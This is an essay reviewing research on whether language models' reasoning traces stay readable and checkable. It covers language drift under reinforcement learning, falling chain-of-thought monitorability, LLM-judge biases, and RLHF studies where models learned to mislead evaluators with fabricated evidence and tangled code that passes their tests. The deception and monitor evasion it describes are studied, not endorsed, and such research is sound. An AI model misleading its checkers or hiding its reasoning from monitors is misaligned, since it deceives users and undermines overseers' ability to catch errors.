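These models are now well out of date, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to reason before answering, but more reasoning still doesn't always help. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises as the reasoning trace gets longer, then falls. The common-sense test *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where a model could replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

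*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning traces went with more failures. This correlation alone is weak evidence that the extra reasoning caused the failures, since models tend to write more when a question is hard. Limiting the length of the trace reduced failures, which is better evidence.

These results could occur even if words can capture the grounds for a judgement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers two other explanations: each added step is another chance to make an error, or a long trace exceeds what the model can attend to. Either would hurt performance even on a problem whose solution is easy to state. The newer tests also use different tasks from Liu and colleagues', so we don't know whether a current model would still do worse on the hidden rules or the faces if it reasoned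 first.

### Explaining afterwards

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) gave people contradictory statements and asked them to explain how both could be true, either before or after judging whether the statements contradicted each other. Those who explained first were significantly worse at seeing the contradiction. But asking people to reconcile two statements pushes them toward thinking the statements are compatible, so the result may be due more to the leading instruction than to explaining in words.

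It can be hard to tell whether a language model reasoned its way to an answer or justified one it already had. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step of a written response, the model's chance of reaching the right answer. That chance was high from the first step in 24% of responses when the model did no separate thinking beforehand, and in 61% when it did. In those cases, the response reads like reasoning but mostly sets out an answer the model was already likely to give. The earlier thinking can also include justification. In the tests on beliefs and intentions, models often started from the multiple-choice options and looked for a way to defend one. They did better when they had to reason first and match their conclusion to an option later.

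If writing the trace lowers accuracy, a model could answer directly and justify the answer afterwards, or a second model could write the justification. A checker could also rely on the model's record instead of a justification. GPT-4o was right about the hidden rules 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% of the time when it reasoned first. Suppose its traces let a checker accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the rates invented for System A's checker. Only 84.4% of the accepted answers would be right, so the user would do better to take the direct answers unchecked. With System B's checker, which accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, 97.2% of the accepted answers would be right, and the traces could be worth the loss in the model's accuracy.

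### Experts who answer to outsiders

A justification given afterwards can't spoil the judgment it defends, but a standing demand for justifications may change later judgments. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2002 that transparency encourages people to be less honest, because they shape what they say for public consumption. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), thinks the problem goes further. The argument runs as follows:

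1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the experts' actual reasons are not available to non-experts.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. That pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Some expert reasoning is explicit but takes training to assess, such as the reasoning behind a choice between two climate models. Other expert reasoning is tacit. For example, a skilled pediatrician can see at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention because of an overall impression of its skin, movement and eye contact. Experts who are allowed to use only the reasons they can put into words have to reason more like beginners.

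Nguyen describes three ways experts may respond to demands for public justification. A doctor may act on instinct and then write down a reason that fits the official criteria, which Nguyen calls deception. Under limitation, experts take only actions they can genuinely justify to the public, but still use their expertise to choose among them. An arts agency whose overseers look at ticket sales might consider only plays that will sell reasonably well and then fund the best ones. Under guidance, the agency starts choosing plays because they will sell.

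Deception, limitation and guidance each have a counterpart in a model that must satisfy a checker. Deception would be giving an unfaithful justification for an answer that might still be correct. Limitation is the case described earlier, in which a model gives the best answer from a restricted set. Guidance would change how the model looks for answers, so it could reduce accuracy even where a checkable right answer exists.

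Nguyen's evidence is historical, and most of it concerns crude public measures. For years the watchdog Charity Navigator ranked charities largely by how little they spent on running costs. Charities competed to cut those costs, often so far that they couldn't employ enough staff. Law school administrators at first treated a magazine's rankings as one pressure among several, but within a decade most had made ranking well their main goal. These cases clearly show that a bad target can distort an institution's priorities, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of having to give reasons, because nobody has to explain their judgements to be ranked.

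Nguyen accepts the obvious objection that public reasons expose bias and error. Outsiders often can't distinguish an arts administrator who sees promise in an unknown artist from one who is giving grants to friends, and both may prefer not to explain themselves. The objection also bears on the second premise, because an expert's reason isn't good just because it is hard to express. A prejudice can feel just like a trained intuition to the person who has it. Excluding inexpressible reasons reduces accuracy only if judgments based on them are better than the ones that replace them, and checking this requires an independent measure of the results.

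Such measures exist in some fields. Anyone can see whether a bridge stands up, so the public can judge engineers by their bridges without asking them to explain their reasoning. Nguyen calls this kind of evidence a litmus test and warns that non-experts often choose bad ones, as donors did with running costs. Where there is no good test, Nguyen would demand explanations when the stakes are high and corruption is likely, and accept that some expertise will be wasted.

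Experts could also explain themselves to other experts, who can follow more of their reasons. For example, a philosophy department could send samples of its students' writing to philosophers at another university. That would reassure a state legislator who worried that one department had gone wrong, but not one who suspected that all philosophy was nonsense.

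## What happens to reasoning when only the final answer is rewarded?

Nguyen worried that experts who have to explain themselves to outsiders may start to reason differently. Developers who train a model with an outcome reward don't ask it for an explanation, so it can reason in whatever form works best. This may make the model more accurate, but the reward does nothing to keep its reasoning readable.

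### How the reward reaches the trace

An outcome reward changes the trace, but only indirectly. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, makes responses more likely if they score above the average for the same problem and less likely if they score below it. It adjusts the probability of every token in a response in the same direction, because a single score for the whole response doesn't show which tokens helped. If a successful response contains an odd abbreviation, the abbreviation becomes more likely too.

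Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 80% of the time after a readable trace and 82% of the time after one in a clipped private shorthand. If *s* is the share of readable traces, the expected reward is

0.80*s* + 0.82(1 − *s*) = 0.82 − 0.02*s*

Training then favors the shorthand, if only slightly. With equal success rates, readability could wander in either direction by chance.

Two things work against this. A model starts out with the habits of the human text it learned from, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The model also needs its trace for intermediate results, so it can't fill the trace with random tokens and still solve hard problems. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor without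 anyone training for that. But the model may still be able to use a trace that nobody else can follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for AI safety.

### Early signs

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating example traces. Guo and colleagues reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. When they trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a language-consistency reward, which increased with the share of words in the target language. This made the traces more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance.

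That loss is a small legibility tax, but keeping a trace in one language is a narrower requirement than legibility, since a trace can be entirely in English and still make no sense. A reader who knows both languages might also have followed the mixed traces easily. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing languages counts as a departure from human language, because bilingual people do it all the time.

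Sullivan and Koller reproduce a later, stranger example from GPT-5's internal reasoning, which includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." It came to light when the evaluation organization METR tested the model. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that reasoning models sometimes write nonsensical passages in otherwise valid traces, and that removing those passages considerably lowers performance. This suggests that the models were using text that looks meaningless to people, but cutting pieces out of a trace could also disrupt a model even if the pieces held no information.

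Most cases are much milder. Users of Anthropic's Claude models complain of sentences like "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. A more misleading kind of change keeps ordinary words but alters what they refer to. One of Sullivan and Koller's own small models produced a trace about a dog's grooming that mixed up the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog.

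### A definition of language drift

Sullivan and Koller call all of this language drift and define it mathematically. Let *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the probability that human language assigns to trace *z* and answer *y* for prompt *x*, and let π(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the model's probability for the same pair. The drift for one prompt is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

*D*(*P* ‖ π) = Σ<sub>*z*,*y*</sub> *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) · ln [*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*)]

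and the model's language drift is the average of this over prompts. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. If every response that people would write is ten times less likely to come from the model, the drift is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Nobody can compute *P*, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as a fixed unknown and ask what training can do to the distance from it.

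The paper's Theorem 1 models reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and shows that such a sequence can drift arbitrarily far from how people write. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write and then gives the right answer. Mixing more of this model into the starting model never lowers the expected reward, but it makes human-like traces rarer. If the starting model wrote exactly as people do, the drift would reach about 4.6 nats once only one response in 100 came from the starting model.

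This proves only that the reward permits unlimited drift. On a hard problem, a real model could hardly produce the right answer after writing an irrelevant trace, and no actual training algorithm has to follow the path in the proof. Sullivan and Koller accept that the training method doesn't by itself cause drift.

Theorem 2 covers supervised fine-tuning, which Sullivan and Koller represent as any sequence of models whose fit to the training examples never gets worse. Because the examples include traces, the drift has a finite ceiling, but that ceiling may be extremely high. In the proof, it grows with the largest ratio of a response's probability in human language to its probability in the training data. If one response is a million times more likely in human language than in the data, the ceiling is at least about a million nats. Supervised training on bizarre traces also teaches a model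 to write bizarre traces, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

### Does higher accuracy require drift?

In Theorem 3, Sullivan and Koller show that any limit on drift can be loosened enough for a model to earn a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep improving the most capable models with this kind of training. If drift meant unreadable reasoning, they would have proved that a legibility tax is unavoidable.

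However, the proof doesn't depend on the traces. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the most likely right answer. Human language gives wrong answers some probability, so this perfect model is infinitely far from human language, whatever its traces look like. Mixing a little of the perfect model into any model within a drift limit raises the reward. Doing this to the best model within the limit must therefore push it over the limit, because no model within the limit has a higher reward.

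Take a problem on which human text reaches the right answer with probability 0.9. Suppose a model writes exactly the traces that people write, but after each one it gives the right answer with probability *p*, with its errors spread among the wrong answers as people's are. Its drift is

0.9 · ln(0.9/*p*) + 0.1 · ln[0.1/(1 − *p*)]

The first three rows of the table use this formula. The last row describes a model that writes as people do half the time, including the answers they give, and writes gibberish the other half.

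| Traces | Chance of a right answer | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All as people write them | 99% | 0.144 |
| All as people write them | 99.9% | 0.367 |
| All as people write them | 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| Half as people write them, half gibberish | 95% at most | 0.69 |

The model that is right 99.9999% of the time writes only ordinary human reasoning, yet it has a higher KL divergence than the one that writes gibberish half the time. KL divergence in this direction, KL(human‖model), penalizes a model for rarely writing what people write, and it penalizes strange text only to the extent that it replaces human text. It can therefore rank models in the wrong order when used to measure readability.

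Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in Theorem 3 can come entirely from the answers, but they reply that it is still drift. They also offer a better argument, which concerns hard problems. On a task that people usually fail, most human reasoning traces are wrong. A model that kept those traces but gave right answers would be attaching correct conclusions to wrong reasoning, so its words could no longer mean what they originally meant.

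That is a good reason to expect the traces to change on hard problems, but they could change into other readable traces. Suppose people write a correct solution 1% of the time and a model writes the same solution 99% of the time, with wrong human solutions making up the rest in both cases. The model's drift is about 4.5 nats, far more than that of any model in the table, even though a person could have written every word. A new proof in plain mathematical English also counts as drift, because hardly anyone would have written it.

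The theorem also leaves out how steep the trade-off is, as Sullivan and Koller point out. In the example with unchanged traces, each tenfold cut in the error rate adds only about 0.23 nats, so a developer could stop at an acceptable accuracy after very little drift. Theorem 3 therefore establishes that a model can't be more reliable than human text while matching it exactly, which is hardly surprising. Whether its output must also become harder to read is an empirical question.

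### An experiment with three small models

Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly on tasks that are new to a model, because training then has to find new behavior and may produce new uses of language as a side effect. If the model can already solve a problem, training only has to draw out the solution, which they call behavior sharpening.

They tested this on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that includes Janet's ducks. They took base models (models trained only on next-token prediction) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and trained each with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's worked solutions. They ran each combination five times, for 30 runs in all. They chose models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, because school mathematics is a new and hard task for some of them.

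Language drift can't be computed directly, so the experiment instead tested how well three other small models could predict a trace's answer from its opening part, without seeing the question. A guess was scored on whether it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the trace, whether or not that answer was correct. The researchers repeated this with openings of different lengths. They then compared the two training methods, first using the most accurate version from each run and then using versions with similar accuracy. A negative legibility gap in the table means that the three models were worse at predicting the answers of the reinforcement learning traces.

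| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, most accurate versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

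The untrained models often answered the question and then went on to write new ones, which is why the table gives both a first and a last answer. Qwen's first answer was often right, and Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. Their traces became less legible under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, but Qwen's did not.

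In a further test, models from different runs read one another's traces. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at interpreting one another's traces than the supervised models were, although the models in each group shared a starting model and data. Qwen models strongly showed the opposite. If the Llama and Gemma result holds for larger models, a developer can't rely on a model from another run to read a trace that has drifted.

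The traces also affected the model's answers. When Sullivan and Koller swapped in a different trace, the probability of the original answer fell by an average of 0.34 to 0.92 in the reinforcement learning runs.

The pattern fits the hypothesis about new tasks, but the evidence is weak. Only Qwen could already do much of the task, so the exception rests on one model, which also differs from the others in family, training data and ability. Familiarity could also explain part of the gap, because the supervised models had learned to imitate GSM8K's own solutions, a style the small readers may well have known already. Sullivan and Koller tested only the contrast in Theorems 1 and 2, not Theorem 3, so they did not measure how much accuracy a model loses if its traces have to stay readable.

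### Are accurate models harder to follow?

If training for correct answers generally makes traces less legible, more accurate models should write traces that others find harder to use. Roytburg and colleagues tested this prediction on 84,396 traces that 12 open models wrote for 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admissions tests.

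Transfer utility is the score from the continuation test. Two small models tried to finish each problem from openings of the trace of many lengths, up to the whole trace, and the main score averages their accuracy over all the lengths. A trace scores well if a weak model can solve the problem from a short opening, and badly if it skips steps that only a strong model can fill in. To keep the comparison fair, the score covers only problems that all 12 original models solved.

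More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for trace length. The ranking of models follows this trend only loosely.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 |
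| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

The most accurate of the 12 models ranks 11th for legibility, but one of the two tied for third in accuracy ranks first. The rank correlation between accuracy and legibility is only about −0.18. Without the two GPT-OSS models, both from OpenAI, it is about +0.26, so the more accurate of the remaining ten were, if anything, slightly easier to follow. Roytburg and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 for their own figure, which is much too narrow for a sample of just 12 models, several of them from the same family.

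Trace length was more strongly related to transfer utility, at +0.68. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 write long, repetitive traces that a weak model can continue. The GPT-OSS models write compact traces, and Roytburg and colleagues attribute these models' low scores to training for efficiency. The researchers leave open whether the conflict between accuracy and legibility is unavoidable or exists because nobody has tried to train for both.

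Their more important test was whether transfer utility predicts a weak monitor's ability to spot wrong traces. That ability is much closer to legibility in the sense of a reader being hard to fool. Transfer utility predicted it very well on mathematics. Its rank correlation with the monitor's precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, was 0.90 when the researchers planted an error in each trace and 0.87 when the errors were the models' own. On the logic puzzles, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length, presumably because a small monitor doesn't know enough science to recognize a false claim, however clearly it is stated.

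Tests with planted errors can overstate how well monitors detect wrong reasoning. On GPT-OSS-120B's traces, monitors scored 0.83 with planted errors and 0.47 with natural ones, where 1 means they flagged every wrong trace and nothing else. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. Part of the difference may come from the problems, since problems that a stronger model gets wrong are likely to be harder to check.

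### Traces that teach well and read badly

Transfer utility concerns readers that are themselves language models, and what helps a model may not help a person. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the two directly. They trained four small models on questions about which events in a passage overlapped in time, using four kinds of reasoning for the same correct answers:

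- DeepSeek-R1's original traces
- summaries of those traces by another model, GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the fact
- correct derivations that a program built from the relevant facts

DeepSeek-R1's original traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, the exception being Qwen3-8B. The program's derivations did worse than the summaries and the explanations.

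One hundred people then rated the reasoning from 1 to 5, with 25 people rating each kind. Their ratings almost exactly reversed the order. The program's derivations scored 4.84 on whether people could follow each step without confusion, the summaries 4.54, the explanations 4.28 and the original traces 3.46. People also found the original traces more mentally demanding, rating them 4.65 against 2.31 for the derivations.

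Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces purely to improve performance and produce separate explanations for users. The experiment supports this less firmly than it might seem, because participants rated traces alongside answers but didn't have to find errors. The results therefore don't show which kind of trace would have helped them catch a wrong answer. A summary might have reassured them about a mistake that the original trace exposed. The summaries were also under 100 words, and DeepSeek-R1 is notoriously wordy, so the ratings may partly reflect a preference for shorter text. Even the original traces were readable, if tedious, and scored above the midpoint of the scale for ease of following.

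The wordiness that put people off may have made the traces useful for training, and it is also why DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the top for transfer utility. A trace that spells out every intermediate step can help a weak model but slow down a person who wants to understand the answer quickly. Newer models have moved toward writing less, which may suit the person but leaves the weak model with less to work from.

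### How much current models write down

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. It depends partly on legibility, but even a perfectly clear trace can omit what the observer needs to know. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its trace and better at controlling what the trace contained. According to the card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decrease held across most output lengths, so shorter outputs can't be the whole explanation.

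Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors. OpenAI says nobody intended this, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), a comparison of frontier models, found that Astra's traces were the shortest and least repetitive, and often skipped routine calculations. It also found that strong readers could make almost full use of the traces, but weak readers could make only partial use of them.

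A trace can be in plain English and still be of little use to a checker because it leaves out most of the work. This is different from language drift, in which the wording itself becomes strange. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text.

In November, OpenAI published its own account of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026). As rough proxies for monitorability, its researchers measured how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how far it can control what it writes. Base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the written reasoning. Pachocki calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become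 harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the study followed OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the newer ones can increasingly solve complex tasks without a detailed record of intermediate steps. This finding is about ability, and the models may still write out steps they could skip. The magazine also notes that, in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading a monitor.

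If Pachocki is right about the causes, the outcome reward is only one of them. A model that needs its trace has to write the important steps somewhere in it, even if it words them oddly. Better prediction and new architectures reduce that need before reinforcement learning begins. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for a strong link between a base model's skill at prediction and what later versions can do without a trace. The post also mentions a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing each token.

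Developers can recover some of the written reasoning by using more computing time. According to Inc. Russia's summary of earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long reasoning trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one, and was easier to monitor. The legibility tax in that case is the extra computing time, with no loss of accuracy, although the bill may be large for a company that handles millions of requests.

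Training can also reward the trace for something other than the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs neither correct answers nor a monitor. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable for different reasons; in one, training had compressed the traces. Monitorability improved in all three. But a trace in a private code could in principle be just as informative, so this reward doesn't guarantee that a person can read the trace.

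## What happens when the reward is a checker's approval?

Most requests to a language model have no answer key or test to base an outcome reward on, so developers often reward a checker's approval instead. The checker may be a person, a reward model or another language model acting as a judge. Training on approval discourages private shorthand, because a checker is unlikely to approve what it can't follow. But it also rewards wrong answers that look right to the checker.

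### Three ways to earn more approval

In the notation of the invented comparison of Systems A and B (*a* for accuracy, *t* for the acceptance rate of right outputs, *f* for the false positive rate), the share of all outputs that the checker approves is

*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*

An approved answer earns the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so training can raise approval by making the model more accurate (a higher *a*), its right answers easier to recognize (a higher *t*) or its wrong answers more convincing (a higher *f*).

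System A is right 80% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so 78% of its outputs win approval. Approval would rise three points if accuracy rose five points or if the checker's false positive rate rose 15 points. If the system were right only 20% of the time, five points of accuracy would still add three points of approval, but so would a rise of less than four points in the false positive rate. Misleading the checker therefore raises approval most on problems that the model usually gets wrong. Each point of accuracy adds *t* − *f* points of approval, where *t* and *f* are the rates at which the checker accepts right and wrong outputs, so greater accuracy doesn't raise approval if the checker accepts both equally often.

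### Training a model to win people's approval

The best-known test of this on real people is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They distinguish three rewards:

- True correctness, *R*\*, is whether the output is right according to an answer key or a full set of tests.
- Human judgment, *R*<sup>human</sup>, is what a person with limited time decides.
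- The training reward, *R*<sup>train</sup>, is an automatic stand-in for human judgment, which costs too much to collect for every output during training.

The stand-in, *R*<sup>train</sup>, imitates people's judgments, so it is likely to share their weaknesses. Wen and colleagues hypothesized that a model that learns to exploit *R*<sup>train</sup> will also fool people who had no part in its training.

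For the reading task, a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, then argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's ratings of arguments about such questions. The general one learned from the website Chatbot Arena, where users compare responses from two models.

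For the programming task, a Deepseek-Coder model of the same size wrote solutions to algorithmic problems and received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. This is a low bar, but people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), and nearly as strongly as they did with one another (0.63).

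Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
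|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The false positive rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first column, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If about half of that model's answers were right, the evaluators must have accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

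The evaluators worked diligently, using the full three minutes on the passages both times and spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Most of them still got worse, including nine of the ten programmers, though with so few programmers their result only just reached statistical significance.

The wrong answers themselves changed after training. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and some of the evidence it made up was plainly irrelevant. Afterwards, it defended one option throughout and made up more convincing evidence. One fabricated quotation included figures for what open-access publishing would add to the British economy, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

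The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests. The code also had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their tests. In one comparison, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's own tests, and its clear structure let evaluators find the error. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluator tried.

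As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy went up, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had when they rewarded approval, which had made wrong answers persuasive. But the reading model's arguments became unconvincing, presumably because the reward no longer depended on them. Evaluators had trouble recognizing right answers and often said they were unsure.

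### A failed replication

The conditions made the evaluators easy to fool. They had three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read. The models were also small by 2024 standards. Wen and colleagues can fairly reply that companies often rely on ratings from untrained people who spend about a minute on each response. Model size could affect the results in either direction, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but may defend them better.

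Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem when they tried to build on the work. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, and that the reward models received none of the story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the truncated examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.

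So the model usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it. *t* and *f* were therefore nearly equal, so accuracy added almost nothing to the reward, and persuasion was the main thing left to learn. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward, but fixed the setup by giving the whole story to both the model and the reward model, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they took the stories away again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the older model or its prompt may have contributed to the original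 fall in accuracy.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest companies, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The first point is reasonable, but the second is less convincing because their own evaluators had the story, and the original paper mentions neither choice while presenting its method as standard practice.

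The critique doesn't show that the repaired model is harmless, though. Accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also tested only one of the three setups. In programming, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues would still be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original study, although it rests on only ten evaluators.

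Both sides accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some experimental support. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also substantially increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). These results measure misleading language, not how many wrong answers people went on to accept.

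### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges, both to compare other models and to supply rewards, because they are cheaper than people. But factors unrelated to correctness easily sway these judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews earlier work that found they tend to favor responses that are long, fluent, neatly formatted or full of appeals to authority, as well as those from their own model family. The order of the responses also affects their judgments. Model judges mark down expressions of uncertainty, which human judges don't, so training on their approval could teach a model to hide its uncertainty.

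These effects have shrunk but not gone away. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases and found an overall susceptibility of 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early chat model, compared with 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. Claude's susceptibility was about twice its overall rate for attractive formatting (22.1%) and for statements about what most people think (19.5%). *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) also found that majority opinion had a strong effect. Across nine sets of questions, cues about it produced an average downward shift in scores more than 20 times as large as emotional tone did.

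Even a judge that is fooled by only 10% of wrong answers can reinforce errors, because the model attempts each problem many times during training. Suppose each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of fooling the judge. If the model gives 20 wrong answers to the same problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. Training then makes answers like that one more likely.

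Several groups are trying to make judges more robust. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares warning the judge about a particular bias before it starts with having the judge, or a separate critic, look for bias in the first verdict before judging again. Its tests include wrong answers with invented citations, and pairs in which the wrong answer has equations and headings while the right one is in plain text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* proposes retraining judges to resist the biases it measures. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for long responses differs between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

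All of these remedies need someone to identify the bias first, and a model in training may find one that nobody has listed. They also can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks.

### When does an explanation help someone catch a mistake?

People who use a model's answers are checkers too, and developers often show them an explanation in the hope that they will notice when the answer is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 recruits on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from law school admissions tests. They chose examples on which the people and the AI were about equally accurate. In earlier studies, which had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people, who could do better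 simply by agreeing with it more.

The AI's advice helped people, but adding explanations produced no significant further gain on any task, even when experts wrote them. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which largely canceled out. On book reviews, however, explanations helped people reject the AI's wrong answers, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to see.

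Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that such results occur because an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, highlighting the route lets anyone confirm this in seconds, much as a certificate does in complexity theory. But if an AI calls a review positive, highlighting the words that influenced it doesn't verify the answer, because the review may still be negative overall.

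How much an explanation helps someone check an answer also depends on the question. If the AI claims that one of the maze's three exits is the closest, showing the path to that exit does very little to verify the claim. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit. They also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision, because people can check a route through a maze just as easily if the AI found it some other way.

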